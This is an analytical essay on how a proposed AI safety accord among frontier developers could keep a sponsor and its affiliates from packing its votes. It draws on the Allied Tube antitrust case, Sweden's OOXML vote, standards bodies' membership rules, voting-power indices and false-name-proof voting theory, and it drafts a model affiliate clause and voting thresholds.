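The National Fire Protection Association is a private American body whose electrical code many state and local governments adopt as law. In 1980 the code let builders run wires through steel pipes, called conduit. Indian Head, a manufacturer of plastic conduit, asked the association to approve its product too. An expert panel agreed, and the proposal then needed only a simple majority of the members at the annual meeting.

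According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), Allied Tube, the largest American producer of steel conduit, then agreed with other steel companies and its own sales agents to pack the meeting. They recruited 230 new members and paid over $100,000 for their fees and attendance. Allied's 155 recruits included staff from two divisions that sold nothing electrical, and the wife of a sales director. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits how to vote. None of the recruits spoke in the debate, and the plastic proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 recruits voted, the proposal would have won by 390 to 164 without them.

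The association's board rejected an appeal because the steel companies had got around its rules without breaking any. Indian Head then sued under antitrust law, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million, to be tripled. Allied argued that it was immune because companies may lobby governments and so many governments copy the code. The Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that packing a private body did not deserve the protection that lobbying has, and that obeying the association's rules did not by itself make Allied's conduct lawful. The dissenting justices complained that lower courts would struggle to tell which efforts to influence a private code were still protected. An AI accord that sets standards for its members' products would face the same uncertainty.

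The jury also found that Allied had acted partly from a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe. The belief had some scientific basis, because burning plastic might release toxic fumes in tall buildings. The association nevertheless approved plastic conduit for low buildings in 1984 and for all buildings in 1987. A developer that packed an AI accord with supporters might be just as sincere about safety, but it could try to persuade the existing members instead.

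The association now lets people vote at its technical meeting only if they have been members for at least 180 days, according to Hoey (2021), in *Register by to become an NFPA Member and vote at the 2022*. To vote at the meeting on 25 June 2026, people had to join by 25 December 2025, according to NFSA's *2026 NFPA Technical Meeting Voting Guide* (2026). This rule would have stopped the steel companies unless they had started recruiting six months ahead. Giving each company and its employees a single vote would very probably have worked too, because the plastic proposal would have won if the steel side had lost five votes.

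### Microsoft's partners in Sweden

In August 2007 the Swedish Standards Institute had to decide whether Sweden would support making Microsoft's Office Open XML document format an international standard. In the two weeks before the decision, the number of voting members rose from nine to 34, according to *Controversy Mars Swedish OOXML Vote* (McNevin, 2007). *Swedish Standards Vote on OOXML Declared Invalid, SIS to Abstain* (BetaNews, 2007) reports that some joined as late as the day before. Most of the newcomers were Microsoft partners, companies that do business with Microsoft and often sell its products. *Microsoft accused of ballot stuffing in standards vote* (The Register, 2007) reports that they had taken no part in the earlier discussions but paid the entrance fee and voted yes. The format won by 25 votes to six, with three abstentions. McNevin attributes all the no votes and abstentions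 to the original members.

In *Open XML*, Microsoft said that an employee had emailed two partners asking them to join, mentioning marketing activities and extra support, and had withdrawn the message within hours. Microsoft added that the rules allowed late entry, that IBM had urged many of the same companies to vote no, and that Google had also joined late. If so, the rules were equally open to Microsoft and its opponents, which does little to justify them.

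According to The Register's *SIS nixes OOXML approval* (2007), the institute annulled the vote within days because it had evidence that one participant had voted more than once, not because of the late arrivals. Its rules allowed one vote per enterprise. There was no time to vote again before the international ballot, so Sweden abstained. Six of the original nine members had opposed the format, so annulling the vote did not restore the result they would have produced on their own.

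A waiting period of a few weeks would have kept the newcomers from voting. A limit of one vote per corporate group would have made little difference, because the partners were not Microsoft subsidiaries. OASIS, a consortium that develops software standards, requires newcomers to its technical committees to attend two meetings in a row before they can vote. If a committee calls fewer than two meetings within 60 days, newcomers get the vote on the 60th day unless they missed a meeting in that time.

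An AI accord could use a similar rule, but the waiting period should apply only to a newcomer's vote. The accord's safety promises should bind the newcomer from the day it signs. Otherwise, a company that had just reached the frontier could train its next model before the promises applied. A waiting period also wouldn't help when an accord begins, because every founder is new, so somebody would have to check the founders' ties before the first vote.

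### Which members count together?

W3C (2023), the consortium that sets standards for the web, considers two members related if one is a subsidiary of the other, if both are subsidiaries of the same entity, or if they have an "employment contract or consulting contract that affects W3C participation". A subsidiary is an organisation over which a single other organisation has effective control or majority ownership. Related members must disclose the relationship, and in elections to W3C's two elected boards they can nominate only one person and cast only one ballot between them. This wording is from the 2023 edition of the rules, which W3C replaced in August 2025.

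Other bodies don't let affiliates join separately. Energistics (2022), which manages data standards for the oil and gas industry, treats any company that a member controls as part of that member. The OpenInfra Foundation, which supports open-source software for data centres, has a similar rule for its corporate members.

| Body | Members that count together | Result |
|---|---|---|
| W3C | Parent and subsidiary, subsidiaries of one entity, or parties to certain contracts | One ballot in board elections |
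| Energistics | Organisations under common control | One membership |
| OpenInfra Foundation | Companies linked by more than 50% of the votes | One corporate membership |

W3C's approach suits an AI accord better, because a subsidiary's signature can still add coverage. But its definition refers to a single organisation, so it would probably miss companies whose common owner is a person, such as Elon Musk's before their mergers. It also leaves out cloud contracts, loans and licences. OpenInfra's test is easier to apply but even narrower, since it misses control through a large minority stake.

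A limit on each organisation's votes can also fail if it applies only to ballots of the full membership. OASIS gives each organisation one vote in consortium-wide ballots, but does not limit how many representatives an organisation can send to a technical committee, where people earn voting rights by attending. An accord that left the details of its standards to committees would need to limit votes there too.

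### Caps on employers and countries

A body made up of individuals can cap how many come from one employer. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, picks the ten voting members of its nominating committee by lot from eligible volunteers. No more than two can have the same primary affiliation. The UN's scientific panel on AI has 40 members, and no more than two can share a nationality or an affiliation.

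At the OpenInfra Foundation, no more than three directors can have ties to the same corporate group. The rule covers employees, officers and board members, as well as contractors who earned more than $60,000 from the group in the past year. A test like this could have covered some of Allied's sales agents, whom a rule about subsidiaries would have missed. If directors' affiliation is disputed, the board decides without their votes.

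If a job change leaves two members of W3C's Advisory Board with the same employer, one must step down. If this isn't resolved within 30 days, the chair chooses by lot who stays. W3C's *Minutes* (2025) quote a less strict rule for the councils that decide formal objections to W3C decisions. When two council members with the same affiliation vote the same way, their ballots count as one, and when they vote on opposite sides, their ballots cancel out, so one employer never gains more than a single vote's advantage.

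Energistics allows each member only one employee on its five-person board at a time, and the member must normally wait three years before another of its employees takes a seat. A director also can't appoint the person who appointed them, or be succeeded by one of that person's colleagues, which stops two companies from passing a seat back and forth.

Such caps would suit an accord's expert panels and committees, but not its list of signatories. If no country could have more than two companies on the list, four of the six signatories of the White House Accord would have to leave, and the accord would cover much less frontier training.

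### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for safety practices, admits companies mainly for what they do. According to the Forum's *Membership*, an applicant must provide evidence that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must publicly acknowledge the risks and disclose how it evaluates and reduces them. It must also support outside research, have safety reviews that can delay or suspend a release, and take part in the Forum's work and help pay for it for at least three years.

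The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model, for membership purposes, as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. If the best model already in wide use a year ago scores 70 on a broad test and today's best scores 90, a developer whose model scores 72 qualifies despite being far behind the leader. An AI accord could borrow this definition because it adjusts as models improve and covers developers that might soon catch up. The accord would need to retest its members, since one that stopped improving would eventually have no frontier model.

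Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In July 2026, TechCentral described xAI as the only major frontier lab outside it. That claim evidently excludes Chinese developers, which the same article describes as closing in on the frontier.

xAI's models are probably capable enough for the Forum, but its safety record may not be good enough, given its failing grade from the Future of Life Institute. Musk may also simply not want to join. He welcomed a proposal for a separate standards body that month as a good starting point for discussion, so he doesn't seem to oppose all cooperation. TechCentral doesn't report whether xAI ever applied.

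It would be a mistake for an accord to copy the Forum's safety requirements as a condition of entry, because a careless frontier developer is one of the companies it most needs to bind. Admitting such a developer risks giving it a good reputation it hasn't earned, as happened with Responsible Care in the chemical industry. It would be better to let the developer sign, hold it to the promises immediately, and list it as provisional until an outsider has checked that it complies.

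The Forum's published criteria do not mention ownership or funding ties between members, though several members have such ties. This omission does little harm while members mainly share information and develop good practice. If the Forum began setting binding limits by vote, it would need a rule on affiliated members.

### Who decides on admission?

If sitting members decide who is admitted, they can keep out a rival. That risk is hard to avoid. At the Forum, for example, members' representatives make up the operating board and members' fees pay for its work. Nothing suggests that they have refused anyone unfairly, but a rejected competitor would have reason to wonder about their motives.

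The risk will be greater in a body whose standards affect who can sell AI models. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning one, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) says it is modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that polices American stockbrokers. FINRA answers to a government regulator, but The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies intended to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027. If the three founders wrote the entry criteria alone, they could favour themselves without meaning to, for example by requiring tests that only a very large company can afford.

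Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed a different balance in July, with independent technical experts holding a majority on the board, alongside representatives of industry, government and the open-source community, according to TechCentral. AI companies would still pay for it. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, warned that a process limited to companies solves the companies' problems and lets governments appear to be acting.

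W3C instead opens its membership to every organisation, so its members can't shut out a competitor. This is the safer choice when a body works by consensus and allows related members only one ballot in its elections. But it would not stop a sponsor from recruiting friendly companies it doesn't own, as happened in Sweden. Letting existing members vouch for newcomers doesn't solve this either, because a sponsor with a few allies inside can bring in more.

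An accord could avoid both problems by publishing objective criteria and having an independent panel apply them. Members could give the panel evidence about an applicant but would not vote on it. The panel would have to decide within a fixed time, such as 30 days, and give written reasons for its decision, which the applicant could appeal. Members could still put pressure on the panel because it would need money and access to company records.

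### Companies that don't fit the usual mould

Nvidia mainly sells chips, so a promise to restrain frontier training means less from Nvidia than from its customers. Nvidia could still be a useful member, because it could promise things that developers can't, such as helping to confirm where large numbers of its chips are. Suppliers could join as a separate class that makes its own promises and votes on them. This class wouldn't vote on limits for developers, because those limits could reduce suppliers' sales. Nvidia also trains some models, and if one met the frontier test, Nvidia should accept the same limits as any other developer and vote on them too.

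The OpenInfra Foundation prevents any one class of members from dominating its board. Each of its three classes normally chooses the same number of directors, so a sponsor that packed one class would gain at most a third of the seats.

Hassabis would exempt start-ups and academic systems, which makes sense for limits on frontier models because most small developers have no frontier training to restrain. But a start-up may grow quickly, or may turn out to be a large company's project under another name. The exemption should therefore depend on the model a company is training, not on its age or number of employees. Small companies could attend meetings as observers so that they know the rules before they lose the exemption.

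Developers that publish their models' weights can't withdraw a model once other people have copied it, so an accord that required every signatory to be able to recall a dangerous model would exclude them, perhaps unintentionally. But they can promise to test a model before releasing it and to withhold the weights if it fails. Hassabis's plan would apply to both open and closed models. Not every open developer would accept that. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, argues that security comes from wide access.

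The Forum's criteria do not mention nationality, and the Chinese developer Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments. An AI accord could admit Chinese companies on the same terms as others, though it might limit the sensitive information that members have to share across borders. Deciding whether these companies are independent of each other is harder. Two developers should share a vote if the same government controls both as a shareholder, but private companies should not have to share one just because they are under the same laws. If every company that must obey Beijing counted as part of one group, all American companies would also have to share a single vote, because Washington can change the law and restrict their sales too.

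Civil-society groups such as charities and campaigners have no models to restrain, so they should never count towards the number of signatories an accord needs. They would be useful on the admissions panel, provided that each group disclosed its funders, because they have expertise and may be willing to criticise a company when its rivals are not. W3C's rules for associations are relevant to both these groups and industry bodies. They require an association's representatives to disclose who employs them and to act for the association as a whole, not for their employer. Without such a rule, a company could speak once for itself and again through its trade association.

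### A model affiliate clause

An AI accord with joint decisions could adopt the following clause. It combines W3C's shared vote with a broader idea of control and the fire association's waiting period.

1. Signatories belong to one group if one controls another, or if the same person, company or government controls them. Control is the power to decide what an organisation does, through votes, board seats or contract, even if nobody has used it. A government's general power to make laws does not count.
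2. Every company in a group may sign, and its promises bind it from that day. The group counts once towards any required number of signatories and has one vote.
3. Before joining, a signatory names everyone who holds at least 10% of its shares or votes, can appoint one of its directors or can veto its decisions. It also names any supplier, customer, lender or donor that it could not replace within six months. It reports changes within 14 days, and the accord publishes the names.
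4. An investment or contract that falls short of control does not cost a signatory its vote. If signatories promise the same party to join or vote as it wishes, they and that party count as one group.
5. After the accord's first vote, a new signatory must wait 180 days to vote. A company that leaves a group must wait 180 days from its separation before it has a vote of its own.
6. A signatory that stops frontier training loses its vote on limits for developers. If it sells that business, it must require the buyer to take over its promises.
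7. An independent panel settles disputes about this clause. The signatories concerned may give evidence but have no vote.

The figures are matters of judgement. A threshold of 10% would cover Amazon's and Google's expected stakes in Anthropic, which the usual 25% would miss. The fourth rule addresses what happened in Sweden. If Microsoft's partners had promised it their votes, they would have had one vote between them. If they had joined because they liked the format, only the waiting period would have stopped them.

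### A merger

Suppose eight separate companies have signed and decide by simple majority, so a proposal needs five votes to pass. If two of them merge, they become one group on the day the deal closes. That leaves seven votes, and four are now enough to pass a proposal. Coverage stays the same because both companies' promises continue.

When one member agrees to buy another, their votes might have to merge before the deal closes. The purchase agreement often gives the buyer a veto over the seller's major decisions between signing and closing. If that veto covered how the seller voted in the accord, the buyer would already have control. The two companies should therefore show the panel the relevant terms as soon as they sign.

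By contrast, SpaceX and xAI would have shared one vote under the clause both before and after SpaceX bought xAI, because Musk already controlled both companies.

### A minority investment

Under the clause, Anthropic would disclose Amazon's stake, which generally carries no shareholder votes, and both companies would keep their votes in the accord. If an investor instead held 40% of a developer's shareholder votes and could usually decide the outcome of its shareholder meetings, the panel would count the investor and the developer as one group.

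If votes were merged whenever one signatory owned 10% of another, a large developer could buy 10% of a publicly traded rival that kept voting against it. The rival would then lose its separate vote without having agreed to anything. Merging votes only when one signatory controls another makes this tactic far more expensive.

### A cloud contract

An ordinary cloud contract, such as Anthropic's with Amazon, would go on the public list if the developer couldn't replace the service within six months, but it would not affect the developer's vote. If a contract required a developer to consult its cloud supplier before voting, the panel would have to find out whether the developer also had to follow the supplier's advice. If so, the two would share a vote.

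W3C's definition would probably not cover this contract, because it isn't for employment or consulting. The model clause covers any contract but could still miss an unwritten threat. If a cloud company privately warned a customer about its next renewal, the panel would have no document to read, and the customer might be too afraid to report the warning.

### When a business moves or a group splits

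A signatory can change without any shares changing hands, as Inflection did when Microsoft hired most of its staff. Had Inflection been in an accord with this clause, it would have lost its vote unless it still trained frontier models.

Standards bodies usually control what happens to a membership after a sale. OASIS must consent in writing before a membership passes to another company. The Digital Twin Consortium, an industry group for computer models of physical systems, lets a company that buys substantially all of a member's business take over the membership if it agrees to the rules. An accord also has to cover buyers that don't want the membership. Otherwise, a signatory could free its frontier business from the promises by selling it to an outsider, and remain a member with no frontier business of its own.

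A group could gain extra votes by splitting up. The *Bylaws of Serial ATA International Organization*, which govern a computer storage standards body, treat companies as affiliates only "so long as such Control exists". Under that definition alone, a sponsor could sell a subsidiary to a friendly buyer the day before a ballot and gain a second sympathetic vote. The 180-day wait prevents this and gives the panel time to check whether the sale was real and whether the seller can still direct the company by contract.

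### Suspension is better than expulsion

A signatory might hide its owner or break its safety promises, so an accord may need a way to expel it. Energistics' board can end a membership at its own discretion after giving the member at least ten days' written notice of the meeting, and it doesn't have to let the member speak. Those terms would be dangerous in an AI accord, because a sponsor with a majority on the board could expel a company that opposed it.

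Expulsion may also be the wrong penalty. Losing membership hurts a company that depends on a standards body, but an AI safety accord restrains its members, so a developer that leaves may be better off while the others continue. Expelling a developer would free it from its promises. An accord should normally suspend the developer's vote and any benefits of membership instead, and keep holding it to what it signed, so that it could leave only by withdrawing openly.

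## Which voting rules stop a sponsor from deciding alone?

An affiliate clause merges the votes of companies under common control, but only after someone discovers that control. Until then, the voting rule determines how much a sponsor can do with its extra votes. The text of the White House Accord contains no voting rule, so its members could still choose one that limits a sponsor's power.

### Counting decisive votes

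The usual measure of voting power is the Banzhaf index, which Lionel Penrose devised in 1946 and the American lawyer John Banzhaf later reinvented. The calculation covers every combination of voters that could pass a proposal. A voter holds a decisive position in a combination if the proposal would fail when that voter switched from yes to no. A voter's index is its share of all the decisive positions.

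Suppose an accord has seven members with one vote each, and a proposal needs four votes to pass. A sponsor controls its own vote and those of two affiliates, so the three always vote as a bloc. The bloc is decisive when one, two or three of the four independent members join it, which can happen in 4 + 6 + 4 = 14 ways. If all four join, the proposal would pass without the bloc. Each independent is decisive in only two cases: when it alone joins the bloc, and when all four independents vote yes against the bloc. The four independents therefore have eight decisive positions in total, and the bloc has 14 of the 22 overall.

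The sponsor therefore has 43% of the votes but 64% of the power (14 of 22). Each independent has 9% of the power, compared with 14% if all seven members decided separately. If each independent were as likely to vote yes as no, the sponsor's proposals would pass 15 times in 16.

Requiring five votes reduces the bloc's power to 48% (11 of 23 decisive positions) and raises each independent's to 13%. The sponsor needs support from two independents, so its proposals pass 11 times in 16. But the sponsor also gains a veto, because the four independents can't reach five votes without it. A developer that mainly wants to avoid limits on its training would prefer this rule.

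The apparent fall in power also depends on the choice of index. The Shapley–Shubik index, the main alternative, measures how often a voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one when voters join one at a time, across every possible order. By this measure, the bloc has 60% of the power under both rules. Neither index accounts for the independents' opinions of the sponsor, so both are more useful for comparing rules than for predicting votes. If the independents distrust the sponsor and vote together, it will win less often than either figure implies.

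A higher threshold still gives some protection against undiscovered affiliates. If the sponsor secretly controlled a fourth vote, it could pass anything that required four votes, but it would still need one independent member's vote if five were required.

Merging the affiliates' votes works better. The accord then has five voters, any three of whom can pass a proposal, and each has 20% of the power. The sponsor needs two allies and has no veto. Raising the threshold among the original seven can't achieve this, because the bloc still has 29% of the power at six votes and everybody has a veto at seven.

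### Votes by size or money

One member, one vote favours a sponsor with many small companies. Weighting votes by computing power removes that advantage, as a share-based entry condition does. Suppose there are seven members. The sponsor's group has 40% of their computing power (30% in the sponsor and 5% in each of two affiliates), and the four independents have 25%, 20%, 10% and 5%. If a proposal needs more than half the votes and the group votes together, it has 44% of the voting power on the Banzhaf index, which measures how often each voter's support is decisive. That figure would be the same if the group were one company or thirty.

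Weighting votes by computing power favours a sponsor that is one very large developer, since with 51% of the computing power it would need nobody else. It would also reward members for building up computing power, which an accord on restraint should avoid. Weighting votes by money is riskier still, since a sponsor that trained no models could buy votes. Weights based on money can also become outdated. Votes at the World Bank follow shares of its capital, and Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) cites a complaint that American influence there now exceeds what the United States pays.

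A compromise between equal and proportional votes again rewards a group for splitting into more companies. Penrose argued that states in a joint assembly should have votes in proportion to the square root of their populations. If the accord based votes on the square root of each company's computing power, the sponsor's group would have 30% of the votes as one company and 40% as three.

Intelsat, founded in 1964 to run a global system of communications satellites, is the best-known case of votes weighted by use. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the founders estimated each member's use from its international telephone traffic and its domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres. Including those domestic calls increased the American share because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and a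 limit on newcomers' votes kept its share from falling below 50.5%. The choice of what to measure therefore helped the strongest member. If votes were weighted by AI computing power, developers could likewise argue for counting rules that favour them, for instance on whether to include chips that serve users.

Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, so at least some European members had to agree. For budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement dropped to 8.5% after 60 days of deadlock. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them permanently. The Europeans accepted these terms partly because the agreement was temporary. Its replacement, in force from 1973, capped the American share at 40% regardless of use. An AI accord that copied the cap would have to choose its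 majority threshold carefully, because a member with 40% can block any decision that needs two-thirds of the vote.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note its author describes as work in progress, proposes adapting this model for AI. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. The United States would have 52% of the votes in a joint project and could decide most matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy an AI model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. With nine founders, the United States would have to persuade five others.

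The note's draft treaty leaves out the founders' agreement, which matters a great deal. Companies and other non-founders could buy up to 23% of the shares, but companies would get no votes. If companies bought all of that 23% and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points. That is slightly more than two-thirds, enough to make even the major decisions alone.

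The note also proposes physical checks on the strongest member. Leaders of every founding country could use a kill switch to shut down the project's data centres, and nobody could decrypt the model weights unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. Without such checks, a country that hosted half the computing power might ignore a vote it had lost.

### Two majorities at once

A double majority requires a proposal to win two different counts. In the Council of the European Union, most proposals need support from at least 55% of member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. An accord with seven members could require approval from four that together hold more than half of the members' computing power. A sponsor with many shell companies but little computing power would fail the second count, and a single company with most of the computing power would fail the first.

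The table compares the rules for the same seven members. "Groups" means that the sponsor and its affiliates count once.

| Votes needed | Sponsor group's power | Each independent's power | Can the group block alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four of seven members | 64% | 9% | No |
| Five of seven members | 48% | 13% | Yes |
| Three of five groups | 20% | 20% | No |
| More than half of computing power | 44% | 4–20% | No |
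| Four of seven members, with more than half of computing power | 50% | 8–17% | No |
| Three of five groups, with more than half of computing power | 33% | 11–19% | No |

Requiring a majority of members as well as a majority of computing power raises the sponsor's power from 44% to 50%, because the independents can now outvote it only if all four agree. This double majority works much better when it counts groups instead of members. Even then, it favours a sponsor that wants to block proposals, because a proposal fails if it loses either count. If the accord copied the EU's 65% threshold for its second count, the sponsor's 40% of computing power would let it veto any proposal.

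### Separate chambers

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which sets standards for responsible forestry and labels wood and paper products, divides its members into economic, social and environmental chambers. FSC's *Governance* gives each chamber a third of the votes, split equally between members from the global North and South. An edition of FSC's *Statutes* from about 2014 requires a proposal to win a majority in every chamber and two-thirds of the votes overall.

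This structure is a strong defence against packing because a new member dilutes only the votes of other members in its own part of the chamber. If timber companies recruited 230 supporters, as the steel companies did before the American fire association's vote on plastic conduit, the economic chamber would still have a third of the votes. Companies' employees and consultants also belong in the economic chamber, and individuals can hold no more than 10% of the votes in each regional half of a chamber.

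However, a small group can block what most members want. Earthsight's *Key changes blocked by industry at “make or break” FSC meeting in Bali*, by a campaign group highly critical of the FSC, describes votes in October 2022. A motion to make certified wood traceable won 74% of the total vote but failed because the economic chamber opposed it by 54 to 46. The economic chamber also blocked a motion, supported by 69% overall, to require companies that advertise a certificate for handling FSC wood to actually handle some. Since half of one chamber can block a proposal, about a sixth of the total vote is enough to defeat it.

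The same rule protected the campaigners. According to Earthsight, 73% of the economic chamber supported a way to expel members for denigrating the FSC, but the other two chambers rejected it.

In an AI accord with chambers for developers, suppliers and civil-society groups, a sponsor would look for the smallest chamber. If there were only three suppliers, controlling two would let it block every decision. The sponsor might also try to influence which chamber members are assigned to, because a company such as Nvidia could be a supplier or a developer. The FSC's members evidently consider assignment important, since in October 2025 they passed a motion on criteria for assigning newcomers to chambers (FSC, 2025). *Motions Outcomes* (FSC, 2025) also lists a proposal for a fourth, Indigenous chamber, which was not among the motions that passed.

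Chambers are better suited to rare decisions with lasting effects, such as rewriting an accord's text, than to urgent decisions about a dangerous model.

### Rules that make splitting pointless

All these rules depend on knowing how many separate parties are voting, or at least how large each one is. Economists and computer scientists have looked for rules that are safe without this knowledge. They call a rule false-name-proof if no voter ever gains by voting under several names.

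Simple majority voting doesn't stop a sponsor from deciding alone. If one voter prefers option A and two prefer B, the first can invent two more voters and win by three to two. *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) describes a rule that prevents this. If everyone votes for the same option, it wins; otherwise, a coin toss decides. Inventing voters doesn't help, because one opposing vote already forces the toss. But if 100 voters prefer A and one prefers B, A wins only half the time. Among rules that treat both options alike, no rule that removes the benefit of inventing voters comes closer to majority voting.

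*On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) shows that the reason is simple. Suppose that a voter never gains by adding a copy of its own vote, and that no voter is ever worse off for voting. Adding a copy then can't improve the result for the voter. It can't make the result worse either, because the copy is also a voter with the same preferences. The copy must therefore change nothing, so the rule can only take account of whether anyone is on each side, not how many people are.

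For a yes-or-no decision without coin tosses, that leaves two useful rules: one yes vote is enough, or everyone must vote yes. Bonifacio and Fioravanti cite an earlier proof that these are also the only such rules for several separate yes-or-no questions, if voters report their preferences honestly and every result is possible. Even these rules may fail if a voter's preference on one question depends on the result of another, as when a developer would accept a pause only alongside stricter audits.

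An accord could let any single member start a pause and require every member to agree to end it. Affiliates would then give a sponsor no extra power, since it could do as much with its own vote. But every other member, including the most timid and the most hostile, could also start a pause and block its end.

The problem is easier when extra votes are expensive. *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2008) covers the case where each additional vote costs a fraction c of what winning is worth to the voter. Under its rule, when both sides have support, the leading option wins with probability ½ + c × (its lead in votes), up to a maximum of 1. An extra vote raises the chance of winning by at most c, so it never gains the voter more than it costs. If c is 0.15, an option leading four votes to three wins 65% of the time, and one leading five to two wins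 95%. Once c reaches one half, the rule becomes an ordinary majority vote.

A paper company costs almost nothing by comparison. If blocking a safety standard is worth $500 million to a sponsor and each shell costs $5 million, c is 0.01 and an option leading four to three wins only 51% of the time. An accord can raise the cost by admitting only developers that train frontier models, and if the cost is high enough, simple majority is safe against a single sponsor. This works less well if the sponsor already owns such developers or can use the same extra votes in many decisions, and it fails if allies share the cost. With c at 0.15, a rule that withstands cost-sharing gives an option leading five to two only a 66% chance of winning.

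An accord is unlikely to settle its safety standards by lottery, so the practical option is to check identities. Conitzer's *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness* suggests doing this selectively, by checking whether certain votes came from different parties and discarding some of them if they did not. An accord could do this after close votes. If a proposal passed by four to three and two of the four turned out to be affiliates, discarding one of their votes would produce a tie. A unanimous vote would not need checking, because discarding duplicates would not change the result.

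### Do three controlled votes call for ten members?

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) gives a well-known rule for how many faulty machines a computer network can withstand. The paper describes generals who surround a city and must agree, by messenger, whether to attack. Some are traitors who may tell different colleagues different things. With f traitors, the loyal generals can be sure of reaching the same decision only if there are at least 3f + 1 generals in total.

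"The Byzantine Generals Problem" shows that three generals who exchange unsigned messages can't reliably agree on a plan if one of them is a traitor. Suppose a lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, but the other lieutenant reports that the commander ordered a retreat. The first lieutenant can't tell which of them is lying. With a fourth general, each lieutenant can compare three reports and follow the majority. In general, more than two-thirds of the generals must be loyal. By this rule, an accord would need at least ten members to withstand a sponsor that controls three votes, and an accord with seven members could withstand a sponsor that controls only two.

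The theorem applies only partly here, because it is about inconsistent messages. An accord's members can vote in the same room or sign their votes, and Lamport and colleagues show that the limit disappears when nobody can forge a message. A sponsor's affiliates also have no need to lie about how they voted. The original problem could still arise if members relied on private reports, since a developer could tell some members that it had paused training and tell others that it had not. Signed reports that everybody receives would solve this.

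The number 3f + 1 does apply to voting, but for a different reason. Members might want two guarantees: that the independent members can pass a proposal if they all support it, and that no proposal passes without support from most of them. With seven members, three of them controlled by the sponsor, no threshold provides both. If four votes are required, the sponsor needs only one of the four independents to pass a proposal, and if five are required, it can block any proposal. With ten members, three of them controlled, and a threshold of seven, the seven independents can act without the sponsor, and the sponsor needs four of them. In general, both guarantees are possible only if the accord has more than 3f members, where f is the number the sponsor controls, and using signatures doesn't change this.

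Even this version assumes that f stays fixed. Engineers can estimate how many machines will break, but a sponsor may respond to a larger membership by acquiring more members, so adding three independents helps only if the sponsor can't recruit them.

Lamport and colleagues also point out that a few traitors can change a majority vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, and argue that neither choice could then be called bad. This is less reassuring for an AI accord, because independent developers might divide evenly over whether a model is safe even though one of the two answers could be disastrous.

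### Different majorities for different decisions

*Voting rules in international organizations*, by the law professors Posner and Alan Sykes, explains much of the "bewildering variety" of voting rules in these organisations by a trade-off. Requiring more votes for a decision makes agreement slower but leaves fewer members open to exploitation by the others.

Many organisations therefore require more votes for some decisions than for others. Forethought's rough overview, which draws partly on language models, finds that the rules are strictest for decisions about money, security or the founding text. The World Trade Organization requires a two-thirds vote to admit a member and a three-quarters vote to waive an obligation. The International Monetary Fund requires 85% of its weighted votes to amend its agreement, and the United States is the only country with enough votes to block an amendment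 alone.

An AI accord's voting rules should also reflect which mistake would be worse. Suppose that letting a dangerous training run continue would do 20 times as much harm as pausing a safe one. A pause is then worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. Most members may not think a model is dangerous even when the risk is well above 5%, so starting a pause should take fewer votes than ending one.

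In the example, with the affiliates merged, two of the five groups might be enough to start a pause. The sponsor could not do this alone, but it and one ally could try to halt their rivals' work. To limit such abuse, the pause should also bind the groups that voted for it and expire after perhaps 30 days unless three groups vote to renew it. Ending it early could require four votes. A low threshold makes it especially important to find hidden affiliates, because if the accord counted members instead of groups, the sponsor could start a pause with its own three votes.

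No vote on admitting members is needed if an independent panel decides, as the previous section proposed. If members insist on a say, the accord could require a vote to refuse an applicant rather than to admit one. The FSC's *Statutes* come close to this. The board publishes the applications it recommends, and unless at least two members support a written challenge within six months, only a formal confirmation remains. Requiring four of the five groups to agree to a refusal would stop a sponsor and one or two allies from excluding a competitor, but it would also make it easier for the sponsor's friends to get in.

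Changing the accord's text, especially its voting rules, should need at least four of the five groups, because a change could remove every other protection. If three groups could amend the voting rules, they could abolish the right of two groups to start a pause. Unanimity would be safer against a sponsor with a majority, but it would let one member keep the accord from adapting as models improve. Requiring four of five lets any two groups block a change, which is an acceptable drawback for a text that changes rarely.

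### Open or secret ballots

With a secret ballot, a member could take a sponsor's money and still vote as it liked, because the sponsor couldn't see its vote. Japan could reward countries for supporting it at the International Whaling Commission because it could see how each one voted. Secrecy would also protect a developer that feared losing its cloud contract over its vote.

But secret ballots also hide blocs from everyone else. Economists could detect Japan's rewards only because the votes were public, and nobody could run a similar test on an accord that kept its votes secret. Customers, employees and governments also couldn't hold a company to account for opposing a safety standard it claims to support.

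A secret ballot protects members less in a small accord than in a national election. Suppose the sponsor has paid two of seven members to support a proposal. If the proposal gets two votes, including the sponsor's own, the sponsor knows that at least one of the paid members broke the deal. If it gets three, the sponsor can't be sure, because an independent member may have cast one of them. A unanimous result reveals everyone's vote. The sponsor can also promise to pay only if the proposal passes, so that it doesn't need to see individual ballots. Secrecy also does little to prevent outright control, because a parent company chooses who votes for its subsidiary and can replace a representative it doesn't trust.

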